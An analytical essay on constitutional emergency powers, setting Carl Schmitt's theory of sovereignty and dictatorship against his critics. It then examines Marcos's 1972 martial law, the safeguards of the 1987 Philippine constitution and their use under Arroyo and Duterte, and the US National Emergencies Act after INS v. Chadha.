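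A sovereign dictator tries to remove the existing constitution and create the conditions for a new one. He claims to act for the people, who in Schmitt's theory hold "constituent power", an unlimited power to make constitutions that no constitution can take away. Schmitt's model is the National Convention, the assembly that governed France during the Revolution. Schmitt does not count Oliver Cromwell, who dissolved one English parliament after another, as a sovereign dictator, because Cromwell said his mission came from God rather than the people.

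Schmitt thought the contrast was already visible in Rome, between the early dictators and the later ones, Sulla and Caesar. But the contrast depends on the dictator's aim, which he can lie about or change. Hitler's cabinet obtained the Enabling Act as a temporary remedy for the country's distress. Within months, Schmitt was calling it the provisional constitution of the new Germany. Anyone drafting an emergency clause therefore needs a test that does not depend on the ruler's stated purpose.

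### What the president could not touch

Schmitt offered something close to such a test in a 1924 lecture on Article 48 at Jena. He and the jurist Erwin Jacobi argued there that the president could depart from particular provisions of the constitution to save its "political substance" (Marc de Wilde, *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic*, 2010). Most German constitutional lawyers held that the president could infringe only the seven rights listed in the article.

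Schmitt answered, in the version he added to *Dictatorship*, that governments had never limited themselves to the seven listed rights. In October 1923 the national government's commissioner had dismissed Saxony's ministers and a general had stopped its parliament from meeting, although the constitution's federal provisions were not on the list. Schmitt also argued that the article granted two separate powers, one to take necessary measures and the other to suspend the listed rights. In his view, suspending a right cancels it for every authority in the area, while departing from a rule in a single case leaves the rule in force, just as a pardon leaves the criminal law in force.

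This reading greatly enlarged the president's power, but Schmitt set limits to it. The constitution itself could never count as the threat to public order. Article 48 presupposed a president, a Reichstag and a cabinet answerable to it, so the president could not use the article to disable any of them. He could not extend his own term, act without a minister's signature, or delay the election of a new Reichstag beyond the sixty days the constitution allowed. He could take only "measures" suited to the situation, and these did not include declaring war or settling the budget.

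An observer can check most of these limits without knowing what the president intends. If he postpones an election or stops parliament from meeting, he has disabled a body that could call him to account, whatever reason he gives. Schmitt also saw the gap that Hindenburg later used by dissolving the Reichstag. He called the resulting power very odd for the head of a republic but treated it as lawful.

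### The sovereign and the guardian of the constitution

Schmitt published *Political Theology* (1922) between the book and the lecture. It opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state may have to suspend its whole legal order, not every emergency decree or state of siege. He wrote that a constitution can at most specify who may act in such a case, and that this person is the sovereign if nobody can check him. Schmitt thought Article 48 was a mixture, because it gave the president unlimited power but let the Reichstag control his use of it.

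In 1931, Schmitt argued in *Der Hüter der Verfassung* ("The Guardian of the Constitution") that the president should protect the constitution. He thought organised parties had turned parliament into a place where each group tried to impose its own interests. He also rejected a constitutional court, and Vinx summarises his objection as a dilemma in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*. If a statute plainly violates the text, any court can refuse to apply it, so a special court is unnecessary. If the violation is open to dispute, judges who settle it are making a political decision that belongs to the people. Schmitt thought the president could speak for the people because they had elected him directly.

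The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft his country's constitution and served on its constitutional court, replied the same year in a review of Schmitt's book. He pointed out that a president with emergency powers was among the people most likely to break the constitution, and that nobody should be the judge in his own case. He also denied that judging and politics are different in kind. Vinx explains in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that Kelsen saw law as a series of steps in which each act applies a higher rule and also involves some choice. A judge has less choice than a legislator, but both apply higher rules, so a court can review both.

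Kelsen has the stronger argument. Schmitt's dilemma applies equally to a president, who also has to choose between disputed readings and has a larger stake in the result. Vinx adds that Schmitt invoked individual rights to justify restricting parliament and then let the president override those rights.

But a court is vulnerable if the rules on who sits in it are not secure. Kelsen lost his seat after a constitutional reform in 1929. In 1933 the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, was governing by decree under a wartime enabling act from 1917. The court could have struck down his decrees, so he disabled it. Several judges close to the government resigned, and his government then issued a decree that prevented the court from working while their seats were empty.

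Schmitt's last major work before Hitler took office, *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), dealt with parties that use legal means to abolish legal competition. Such a party could win a majority and then, in Schmitt's image, close the door behind it. He concluded that only parties committed to the constitutional order deserved an equal chance to win power. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology* and is sympathetic to Schmitt, reads this as an attempt to save the republic from the Nazis and Communists by having Hindenburg use his powers to the full. Vinx, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds Schmitt's defence of the constitution in these years at times hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian constitution.

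The warning was accurate, and the Basic Law of 1949 took account of it. It puts some principles beyond amendment and lets the state ban parties that set out to destroy the democratic order. But the Constitutional Court decides on a ban, which is much closer to Kelsen's proposal than to Schmitt's.

### The argument step by step

Schmitt's case against binding the sovereign, reconstructed from *Political Theology*, has four steps:

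1. Legal rules work only where conditions are roughly normal.
2. No rule can describe every abnormal situation in advance, or the measures that will end it.
3. Someone must therefore decide whether the situation is abnormal and what to do about it.
4. Whoever decides this stands above the law.

The first step is true of many rules. A court, for example, cannot hold hearings in a town under shellfire. But an emergency rarely makes every rule unworkable at once. An invasion may make voting impossible in one province, but parliament can still meet elsewhere and people can still tell when the president's term ends. Schmitt accepted in *Dictatorship* that a government can suspend a constitution in only part of its territory. And if chaos were so complete that no rule could work, it is hard to see who would carry out the sovereign's orders.

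Step two is the strongest. But although the framers of a constitution cannot foresee an emergency or the response to it, they can still write that a state of emergency ends after sixty days unless parliament renews it. They can also prohibit some measures in all circumstances, such as a president's extension of his own term.

The third step shows that somebody must decide, but Schmitt needs one person or body to decide everything. He took this idea from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought sovereignty could not be divided. Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before setting a law aside, each side would rule in turn, which he considered contrary to all reason. Yet for three centuries the Romans divided the decision among the Senate, a consul and the dictator.

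Schmitt could reply that these bodies may disagree, and that whichever prevails is the real sovereign. A default rule can answer much of this objection. If an emergency lapses unless two bodies both vote to continue it, a disagreement ends the emergency without either body overruling the other.

The mistake in the fourth step is to equate having a choice with being above the law. Vinx objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a legal system has rules about who may decide as well as what to decide. A supreme court's ruling binds people even if it is wrong, but that does not put the judges above the law under which they were appointed.

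Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist who represented his party's Prussian deputies in the case against the national government, raised a deeper objection in *Staatslehre* ("Theory of the State", 1934). He argued that a crowd without rules has no common will and cannot act. Before a state can decide anything, some rule must establish whose words count as its decision. Civil servants, for example, obeyed Hindenburg's decrees because the constitution had made him president. Heller also criticised Kelsen for treating law as if it could be understood apart from the power that makes it effective, since he thought law and power depend on each other.

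Schmitt also defended his thesis by arguing that the sovereign does not need legal recognition, because he is whoever can in fact suspend the law. But as Vinx points out, many western democracies seem to have no one who could do this successfully, yet they plainly have legal orders. A would-be sovereign also needs enough supporters to carry out his decision. This turns Schmitt's thesis from a claim about what law can do in principle into one about who would obey whom in a particular country, and the answer will vary.

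### Who decides, for how long, and who can end it

The impossibility of listing crises in advance therefore does not prevent the law from fixing who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and who can end it. Schmitt's own work supports this conclusion. In a part of the appendix to *Dictatorship* that he had written by 1927, he described what the statute promised in Article 48 should contain:

- narrower triggers, such as war or riot, and a formal declaration, which in some German states already required a law passed by parliament;
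- a complete list of what the dictator may do;
- a set period after which the measures lapse automatically, a right for parliament to end them earlier, and appeals to a court against individual orders.

He noted that if the trigger had been limited to war and riot, a large part of the decrees issued since 1919 would have been unlawful. He thought the Reichstag could enact a detailed statute of this kind by simple majority, but cautioned that the clause had to stay flexible enough for resolute action.

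In *Political Theology*, Schmitt wrote that limits on emergency powers make the question of sovereignty less important but do not remove it. A person drafting a clause can accept this, because the limits are meant to make abuse less likely and easier to recognise, and they can do so even if they would fail in some conceivable catastrophe.

Getting people to comply with the limits is the harder problem. In *Legality and Legitimacy* Schmitt listed three advantages that anyone who lawfully holds power has over his opponents: he interprets vague terms such as "public order" and "danger", officials presume that his orders are legal, and they carry out those orders at once, even if a court may later overturn them. All three helped Papen's commissioners in Prussia while the case was before the court. A time limit leaves these advantages in place until it expires. Requiring a second body to approve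 a measure before it takes effect would remove the third advantage, but would cause delay.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, tried to state when a democracy could safely use what he called constitutional dictatorship. His book *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) examines crisis government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States and lists eleven conditions. Under these conditions, the people who will hold the emergency powers must not decide when the emergency begins or ends. The government must provide at the outset for ending the constitutional dictatorship. No measure may be permanent, and someone must remain answerable for every act.

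Rossiter also requires that emergency rule be indispensable, go no further than necessary and stop when the crisis does, but these conditions depend on judgement. A leader can claim to have met them, and somebody then has to decide whether he is right, which leads back to Schmitt's question of who decides. The conditions about who begins and ends an emergency are much easier to verify, and Article 48 met neither.

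David Dyzenhaus, a Canadian legal philosopher, puts more trust in courts. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he distinguishes a legal black hole, where a statute leaves officials free of any legal control, from a grey hole, where some control exists but is too weak to restrain them. He thinks the grey hole is worse because it makes the government appear to act legally.

His remedy is for judges to insist on reasons and evidence, and for legislatures to create tribunals that can examine secret material properly. He admires Lord Atkin's dissent in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), a British case about wartime detention. The regulation required the Home Secretary to have "reasonable cause" to believe that a person was dangerous. Atkin wanted the court to check whether such cause existed, but the other four judges accepted the minister's own belief that it did. The case shows that judges can apply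 legal tests to an emergency measure without having foreseen the crisis, but also how readily they may decline to do so during a war.

### Restraint without legal limits

Oren Gross's case for breaking the law openly in a crisis is also a reply to Schmitt. Gross accepts that a crisis may call for measures no clause foresaw, but he does not conclude that the official who takes them stands above the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he describes how the public can judge the official's actions. Parliament can pass an act of indemnity, a jury can acquit, or voters can return the official to office. Until one of these happens, the official is a lawbreaker who risks punishment. The proposal fails if the official can use the crisis to choose the judges, jurors or voters.

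Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, are closer to Schmitt. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that the executive acts first and knows more, so legislatures and courts always react too late. After the attacks of September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008, Congress quickly gave the executive broad powers. Statutes meant to limit emergency powers contain exceptions and vague standards that presidents can use.

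But they deny that the result is tyranny, because a president needs public support and has to be believed when he says a threat is real. He may therefore restrain himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or publishing his evidence.

This describes the early weeks of an American crisis well, but political restraint itself depends on law. A president fears voters because the law fixes the date of the next election and lets the opposition campaign in it. Emergency powers over the press, assembly or elections can weaken that restraint directly. Posner and Vermeule may be right that a wealthy, educated public would not tolerate this, but the public would still need a way to recognise when to resist, which a clear legal limit can provide. A soldier who doubts an order wants to know what other soldiers will do, and a vote that has visibly ended the emergency gives all of them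 the same signal.

In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that since the First World War, governments have turned exceptional measures into an ordinary way of ruling. This worries him more than a single seizure of power. Schmitt wanted to keep the exception inside the legal order, while Agamben describes it as a space where law no longer applies but officials still claim its force. One of his examples is the American detention of terrorism suspects without charge after 2001. Tracy Strong notes in a foreword to *Political Theology* that Agamben compares these prisoners' position to that of Jews in Nazi camps.

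Agamben's account fits the years from 1930 to 1932 better than Schmitt's picture of one decisive moment, since decrees replaced statutes gradually in that period. It is less useful for comparing states. A country that leaves old emergencies legally in force may have a serious problem, but not the same one as a country whose government uses an emergency to jail the opposition. Agamben proposes no rule for distinguishing the two.

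### What each position predicts

These writers disagree about which parts of a clause matter, and the history of emergencies can show who is right. The table restates each position as a prediction that evidence could count against. Some of these predictions are inferences from the writers' views, which they did not state in this form.

| Position | Prediction about emergency clauses | Evidence against it |
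|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | Limits fail in an extreme crisis, because whoever can suspend the law in fact will decide | A leader who could have ignored a limit gives up the emergency |
| Kelsen | Clauses hold better where an independent court can annul emergency measures | Such courts approve most abuses, or governments usually disable them first |
| Heller | The same text works only where officials and parties accept common rules | A well-drafted text restrains a government whose supporters reject those rules |
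| Rossiter | Abuse is rarer where the user of the powers can neither begin nor end the emergency | Abuse is equally common where one leader controls all three decisions |
| Dyzenhaus | Real scrutiny of evidence limits abuse, while token review helps to legitimise it | Outcomes are the same under strong and token review |
| Agamben | Emergencies become routine whatever time limits the text contains | Expiry dates regularly end both the emergency and its measures |
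| Gross | Without a usable clause, officials break the law openly and accept a verdict | Officials conceal the breach or control those who judge it |
| Posner and Vermeule | Legal limits add little, and leaders stop where politics stops them | Countries with similar politics but different clauses have different results |

A single case often fits several rows. If a president backs down after parliament votes against him, Rossiter can credit the rule that gave parliament the vote, while Posner and Vermeule can credit the president's lack of support. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to look at how soldiers, officials and party members acted between the vote and the president's decision to back down, and whether the vote changed what they were willing to do.

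## Martial law in the Philippines in 1972 and the safeguards of 1987

President Ferdinand Marcos announced on 23 September 1972 that the Philippines was under martial law. He had fifteen months left in office, and the constitution barred him from serving longer. He stayed until a popular uprising drove him out in February 1986. Even Schmitt had denied that a president could use an emergency to extend his own term. Marcos got around his term limit by using the emergency to replace the constitution. The Filipinos who drafted the next constitution in 1986 kept a martial law clause but rewrote it to guard against his methods, and two later presidents have used the new version.

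### The clause of 1935

Article VII of the *1935 Constitution of the Republic of the Philippines* let the president suspend habeas corpus or place all or part of the country under martial law in case of "invasion, insurrection, or rebellion or imminent danger thereof", if public safety required it. The clause set no time limit, did not define what martial law allowed, and gave Congress no part in the decision and no power to end the emergency.

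The president could declare martial law alone, but under Article VI he needed Congress to grant him emergency power to make rules. Congress could do so by law in a war or other national emergency, but only for a limited period and under restrictions it chose. This arrangement resembled the German enabling acts of 1923.

Marcos took office on 30 December 1965 and won re-election in 1969. The constitution limited presidents to eight consecutive years, and resigning early did not restart the count, so he had to leave office by 30 December 1973. To change this rule, three-quarters of the members of each chamber of Congress had to propose an amendment or call a convention, and voters then had to approve the proposed change in an election. Congress called a convention, which began work in June 1971.

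### The suspension of habeas corpus in 1971

On 21 August 1971 attackers threw two grenades at the platform of an opposition rally in Plaza Miranda, a square in Manila, killing eight people and injuring nearly all the Liberal Party's candidates for the coming election. Marcos blamed Communists. On 23 August he announced that he had suspended habeas corpus for people detained for rebellion. The proclamation bore the date of the attack, and the Philippine Constabulary, a military police force, had begun arrests the day before the announcement.

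Several detainees went to court. The government replied that the president's finding of a rebellion was "final and conclusive" and that he could not fully disclose his evidence without revealing state secrets. It relied on rulings from 1905 and 1952. After the first petitions arrived, Marcos amended his proclamation. The original described a conspiracy to rebel, and the new text added that the conspirators were "actually engaged" in rebellion.

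In December 1971, the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled in *Lansang v. Garcia* that judges could examine the facts behind the president's suspension of habeas corpus. But it asked only whether he had acted arbitrarily, and it upheld the suspension. Marcos could now expect a court to hear a challenge to his emergency powers but probably rule in his favor.

### The declaration of September 1972

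By then Marcos had been preparing for two years. In December 1969 he asked his justice secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, to secretly study the president's military powers, according to *The anniversary of the declaration of martial law is on September 23*, the Martial Law Chronicles Project's copy of an account in the government's Official Gazette. A week after receiving the report, he told Enrile to draft the documents for martial law. Two other officials warned him that martial law would give him absolute power. In May 1972 he had the military update its list of people to arrest, and on 1 August he discussed possible dates with Enrile and a few commanders.

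The country did face violence. Inquirer News' *September 1972* (2016) counts twenty bombings in Metro Manila between March and September. But Senator Benigno Aquino Jr., a leading opponent of Marcos, told the Senate on 13 September that Marcos planned to use such bombings as a pretext.

On the evening of 22 September, Enrile, by then defence secretary, reported an attack on his convoy in a suburb of Manila. Within about two hours, Marcos had written in his diary that the attack made martial law "a necessity". A driver who lived nearby said he had seen men get out of a car, which was then riddled with bullets from a second car. Enrile said in 1986 that the attack was staged, though he has also described it as real. UP Diliman's *Ambush of Enrile* (2024) dates the disclosure to 1976 and reports that Marcos had told Enrile to "Make it look good." Whether or not the attack was staged, it did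 not cause the decision, since Marcos wrote in an earlier diary entry that he had finished preparing the proclamation at 8 p.m. on 21 September, the day before the attack.

Proclamation 1081 is dated 21 September, although some accounts put the signing on the 17th, the 22nd or the morning of the 23rd. Marcos considered seven his lucky number and wanted a date divisible by it. He later said that martial law took effect at 9 p.m. on 22 September, but his press secretary did not read the text on air until 3 p.m. the next day, and Marcos himself did not speak until that evening.

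In the eighteen hours before the first broadcast, soldiers arrested Aquino and began working through a list of 400 people to arrest. By 4 a.m. they were holding about a hundred, including other senators and newspaper publishers. They closed newspapers and broadcasters, and the government cancelled flights and blocked incoming overseas calls. By the time Filipinos learned of the emergency, many of those who might have organised opposition were already in a military camp.

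Congress could do little either, because once it adjourned it had no lawful way to reconvene itself for four months. Its leaders had agreed on 21 September to extend the special session by two days and adjourn on the 23rd. Only the president could call another special session, and the next regular one was due on the fourth Monday of January.

Marcos took over direction of the entire government with *General Order No. 1* (1972) and ruled by decree. According to the Daily Tribune's *Martial law* (2025), which draws on the scholar Alex Brillantes, the proclamation gave two aims, "to save the republic" and "to reform society". The 1935 clause contained nothing like the second aim, and nobody could say when Marcos would have achieved it. Sulla's commission to reform the Roman constitution had been just as open-ended.

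The notes to *Marcos Diary Entry, 25 September 1972* (2012) mention that Marcos had dismissed some judges and that Fred Ruiz Castro, a Supreme Court justice, asked him at a meeting whether martial law was a coup.

### How the emergency replaced the constitution

The constitutional convention kept working under martial law, with several delegates in detention. It approved a draft on 30 November 1972, according to Jur.ph's *Javellana vs. Executive Secretary*. The draft introduced a parliamentary system and dropped the eight-year limit. Its transitional provisions gave Marcos the powers of both president and prime minister until he convened an interim assembly, with no deadline for doing so. They also made his decrees part of the law of the land, even after martial law ended.

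The draft still needed the voters' approval. Marcos scheduled a plebiscite for 15 January 1973 and then postponed it. Instead he created "citizens' assemblies", local meetings open to residents aged fifteen and over, although the voting age was twenty-one. They met between 10 and 15 January, and many voted by a show of hands. On 17 January Marcos proclaimed that almost 15 million people had approved the new constitution and about 744,000 had rejected it. The new constitution abolished the old Congress, which had been due to meet five days later.

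Josue Javellana and others asked the Supreme Court to stop the government from enforcing the new constitution. In *Javellana v. Executive Secretary*, decided on 31 March 1973, six of the ten justices found that the ratification had not followed the 1935 rules. But two of those six, including Castro, the justice who had asked about a coup, joined the other four in voting to dismiss the case. The two thought the decisive question was whether the people had accepted the new constitution, and that this was not for judges to answer. The judgment ended by declaring that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating the new constitution as in force.

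Marcos had followed the rules for proposing a new constitution but broken the rule for ratifying it. The emergency clause enabled him to jail opponents, close the press and keep Congress from meeting while he replaced the election with the assemblies. Hitler's cabinet had at least formally obtained a two-thirds vote for the Enabling Act, whereas Marcos needed judges to overlook a breach that most of them had recognised. The judges were in a weak position by then, and four were willing to rule against him even though this would have meant telling a president who controlled the army to bring back a Congress he had closed.

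Later cases built on *Javellana*. In September 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining petitions for release from people arrested in 1972. It held that martial law was a political question and noted that the 1973 constitution was already in force. In 1981 it answered another challenge by saying it was "much too late in the day" to deny that the constitution applied.

Marcos then made his decree power independent of martial law. In October 1976 a referendum held under martial law approved Amendment No. 6, which let him issue decrees whenever he judged that a grave emergency existed or threatened, or that the legislature had failed to act adequately on an urgent matter. He formally lifted martial law on 17 January 1981, after more than eight years, but kept the power to issue decrees. Checking only whether the emergency was over would have missed that its main power had become permanent.

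### The safeguards in section 18

Corazon Aquino, the widow of the senator assassinated in 1983, became president after the uprising and appointed a commission to draft a new constitution, which voters ratified in 1987. The commission wrote Article VII, section 18 in close response to the events of the Marcos years.

| Rule in section 18 | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Martial law requires an actual invasion or rebellion, and public safety must require it | The 1935 clause also covered insurrection and "imminent danger" |
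| The president's declaration lasts at most 60 days unless Congress extends it | Martial law lasted more than eight years |
| The president must report to Congress within 48 hours | In 1972 the arrests began before any announcement |
| Congress meets within 24 hours, without waiting for a call | Only the president could call a special session |
| A majority of all members of Congress, voting jointly, can revoke martial law, and the president cannot overrule them | Congress had no stated power to end martial law |
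| Any citizen can ask the Supreme Court to review the factual basis, and it must decide within 30 days | The court took two years to rule on the detainees' petitions, then called martial law a political question |
| The constitution stays in force, the legislature and civil courts keep working, and military courts cannot try civilians where civil courts function | Marcos ruled by decree without Congress and used military tribunals |
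| A suspension of habeas corpus covers only people charged with rebellion or offences connected with invasion, and the authorities must charge detainees within three days or release them | Senator Jose Diokno spent almost two years in detention without charge |

Section 18 also makes martial law lapse unless a majority of Congress votes to continue it, whereas under the 1935 clause it continued until the president ended it. Another provision limits a president to one six-year term.

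The commission had reason to put court review in the constitution itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court abandoned even the narrow test of *Lansang*, and six days later an opinion in another case reaffirmed the test, but without clear majority support.

On other points the drafters chose speed over control. Their first draft required Congress to agree before a suspension of habeas corpus took effect. They dropped this requirement by 28 votes to 12, because a president might have to act before Congress could meet. They also left the president a lesser power to call out the armed forces against "lawless violence", with no time limit and no vote in Congress. They thought this power would be enough to deal with an imminent danger.

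### Maguindanao, 2009

Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo was the first president to use section 18. In November 2009 gunmen led by members of the Ampatuan clan, her political allies, massacred 58 people in the southern province of Maguindanao. On 4 December she declared martial law in most of the province and suspended habeas corpus there. Critics objected that the massacre was not a rebellion.

The Senate passed a resolution stating that the declaration violated the constitution, and both chambers agreed to meet jointly on 9 December, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines recounted in *Padilla v. Congress of the Philippines* (2017). Arroyo lifted martial law on 12 December, before Congress could vote. Court review worked much less well. The Supreme Court did not decide the citizens' petitions until 2012, when it dismissed them in *Fortun v. Macapagal-Arroyo* because martial law had long since ended.

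Martial law lasted eight days, but it is unclear how much section 18 did to shorten it. The joint session forced Arroyo's ministers to defend the claim of rebellion in public. Her allies dominated the House of Representatives, though, so Congress was unlikely to revoke the declaration, and by 12 December the authorities had arrested several leaders of the clan. She may have ended martial law because she had little left to gain from it and was losing support over the controversy.

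### Mindanao, 2017 to 2019

On 23 May 2017 fighting broke out in Marawi, a city on the southern island of Mindanao, between government forces and the Maute and Abu Sayyaf groups, which had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State. That night President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law and suspended habeas corpus in all of Mindanao. By early July the battle had killed 418 people, 303 of them rebels.

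Duterte sent his report to Congress within 48 hours. The Senate voted 17 to 5 to support him and 12 to 9 against a joint session, and the House backed him in a voice vote. Opponents then asked the Supreme Court to order a joint session. In *Padilla*, the court ruled that the chambers are required to meet jointly only to vote on revocation, and that they must do so if either chamber resolves to revoke.

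The petitioners objected that Congress cannot know whether a majority favours revocation until both chambers have met. This objection is arithmetically weak, because a majority of all members cannot favour revocation unless a majority of at least one chamber does. Their stronger argument was that a joint debate lets senators and representatives hear each other's reasons and puts every vote on record. The House voted by voice, so citizens could not see how their own representative had voted.

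The Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled on the challenge to the declaration itself much faster than it had in 2012, deciding *Lagman v. Medialdea* (2017) on 4 July, 29 days after the first petition. It strengthened the safeguard in one respect by holding that it need not wait for Congress to act first, setting aside what it had said on this in *Fortun*. But it adopted a lenient standard of review, and eleven of the fifteen justices voted to uphold martial law across all of Mindanao.

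Under the ruling, the president needs only probable cause, meaning evidence that a rebellion is more likely than not. The Supreme Court of the Philippines looks at the facts he chose to include in his proclamation and report, but does not check whether each one is accurate. The petitioners argued that several were false, including claims that rebels had overrun a hospital, ransacked a bank and burned two schools. The court said that the news interviews they cited were hearsay and that the undisputed facts were sufficient. It also let the president choose the territory, because a rebellion has no fixed boundaries. For example, it said he could place all of metropolitan Manila under martial law if rebels seized the court's compound there. When the petitioners asked for reconsideration, the court repeated that requiring accuracy would set a higher standard than the constitution does.

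Some deference was reasonable. The court had thirty days to rule, a battle was under way, and few people doubted that armed men had tried to take a city. The justices also held a closed session with military officials. But the test would offer little protection against a president who lied. Marcos's 1972 proclamation might well have passed it. A staged attack on Enrile would not have mattered if other facts pointed to a rebellion, and a Communist insurgency did exist. Marcos could also have decided for himself to impose martial law on the whole country. To prevent another 1972, Filipinos would have to rely more on the time limit and on the rules that keep Congress and the courts open.

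Congress extended martial law three times beyond the 60 days for which the president could declare it. On 22 July 2017, the day the 60 days ended, Congress voted 261 to 18 to extend it to the end of the year. In December 2017 it added all of 2018, by 240 votes to 27, and a year later it added 2019, by 235 to 28. In total, martial law lasted more than two years and seven months.

The rule on joint voting applies to extensions too. The drafters had adopted it so that a deadlock between the chambers could not prevent revocation. But the House had nearly 300 members and the Senate only 24, so a large House majority could extend martial law even if every senator objected. Separate voting would have let the Senate block an extension, but also a revocation. The drafters could have avoided both problems by requiring each chamber to approve an extension while letting a joint majority revoke martial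 law. In 2017 the voting rule made no practical difference, because most senators supported Duterte.

By the time of the second extension, the original reason for martial law had largely gone. Duterte had announced the liberation of Marawi in October 2017, and the leaders of the siege were dead. Opponents of the extension argued that the government was now citing the danger of a future rebellion, a ground the drafters had deliberately removed from the clause. They added that the head of the armed forces could not tell the court which martial law powers his troops had used, and that rebels controlled only about 6 percent of Mindanao's villages and neighbourhoods.

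The Supreme Court of the Philippines upheld the extension in *Lagman v. Pimentel III* (2018). It found that the rebellion persisted because surviving fighters had regrouped, recruited about 400 members and kept carrying out attacks. It also let the government cite the New People's Army, the Communist guerrilla force, as a ground for the extension, although Duterte had not named the group in 2017 because peace talks were under way. The court held that the constitution limits neither the number nor the length of extensions. It declined to review how Congress had deliberated. The joint session had lasted three hours and 35 minutes, with three minutes for each member's questions, though some received more time on request.

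The attacks the court listed were serious and support its finding that an armed threat remained. But Communist and separatist groups had been fighting in Mindanao for decades. If such an insurgency is enough to show that a rebellion persists, the requirement of a rebellion no longer limits how long martial law can last, and when it ends depends almost entirely on whether the president asks for more time and his majority in Congress agrees. Martial law lapsed on 31 December 2019 because Duterte did not request another extension.

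Other parts of section 18 held. Congress and the civil courts stayed open, Mindanao voted in the midterm elections of May 2019, and Duterte left office in 2022 at the end of his only term. This is only limited evidence that the safeguards work, because he had large majorities in Congress and did not try to use martial law to stay in power. Neither his declaration nor Arroyo's shows what would happen if a president refused to accept a revocation or sent soldiers to close Congress.

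Section 18 barely regulates the emergency that lasted longest. In September 2016 Duterte had declared a state of national emergency over lawless violence in Mindanao, using the power to call out the armed forces. The declaration needed no vote in Congress and had no expiry date, so it continued after martial law lapsed. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., Duterte's successor as president and the dictator's son, lifted it in July 2023.

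## National emergencies in the United States and the rule for ending them

An American president can keep a national emergency in force for decades by publishing a notice once a year, whereas a Philippine president needs a majority in Congress to keep martial law going beyond 60 days. The U.S. Congress can end an emergency against the president's will only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It did not plan this when it passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let simple majorities in the two chambers end an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled out that method in 1983, in a case about a deportation.

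A national emergency in the United States is milder than martial law. The declaration itself suspends no constitutional rights. It lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has granted in other statutes.

### The act of 1976

In 1973 a special Senate committee reported that four presidential declarations of emergency were still in force. The oldest dated from March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. The others concerned the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and a balance-of-payments crisis in 1971. None of the four had an end date, and together they gave the president access to about 470 statutory powers.

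Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which Gerald Ford signed on 14 September 1976. Two years later, the act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations. It also set rules for new ones. The president must publish each declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he sends Congress a notice renewing it. Each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months on whether to end the emergency, according to the text reproduced in the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

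The strongest check was the concurrent resolution, which takes effect when both chambers pass it, without going to the president. Dayton (2023), in *Never Ending Emergencies*, told a House subcommittee that any member of either chamber could force a vote on one. Congress therefore gave presidents broad powers believing it could take them back by simple majority.

The act does not define an emergency or set out what a president may do in one. Those powers depend on a long list of other laws, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, has catalogued more than 130 such provisions. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), they include powers over communications infrastructure, bank accounts and domestic transport.

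The yearly expiry has restrained presidents very little, because the person who declares the emergency also renews it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that one of the two emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The president then renewed it despite the lapse.

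The six-month review failed sooner. The act's wording seems to require Congress to vote, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a guide to the procedure, notes that both chambers appear to read it as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution. Congress first voted on ending an emergency in 2019, more than forty years after it passed the act.

### INS v. Chadha

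In the 1970s Congress often delegated a power but kept a "legislative veto", the right to cancel particular uses of that power. Under the immigration statute, for instance, either chamber could overturn the executive's decision to suspend a deportation. The House overturned the suspension for Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, and he sued.

In *INS v. Chadha* the Supreme Court held that such a vote is an act of lawmaking, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it. The case concerned a veto by a single chamber, but the reasoning also applied to the concurrent resolutions in the National Emergencies Act, which did not go to the president.

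Congress amended the act in 1985 so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. A president is unlikely to sign one if he wants to keep the emergency, so his opponents usually need enough votes to override a veto. Congress made the same change to its laws on war powers and arms sales.

Dayton points out that some legislative vetoes survived informally. The Defense Department does not consider itself legally bound to ask congressional committees before it moves certain funds, but it still asks because it needs a new budget from them every year. A president who wants to keep an emergency going needs nothing further from Congress, so Congress has no similar leverage over him.

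### What the default does to the votes

The table shows the votes each rule requires if all 100 senators and 435 representatives take part and the president wants the emergency to continue.

| Rule | Votes to end the emergency | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, 1976 | 51 senators and 218 representatives | 50 senators or 218 representatives |
| Joint resolution with a veto, since 1985 | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
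| Expiry unless Congress approves | none | 51 senators and 218 representatives |

Under the current rule, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the whole House want to end it. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress approved them, the president would need a majority of the House and 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

The figure of 51 assumes that the Senate gets to vote. The Senate's ordinary rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators could let an emergency lapse by prolonging debate. Reform bills therefore include fast-track procedures that guarantee a vote.

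Changing the default would also matter because Congress usually does nothing. At present, an emergency continues if party leaders want to avoid a vote or the matter is too obscure to interest anyone. In 2022 the Senate voted twice to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the House took up neither resolution.

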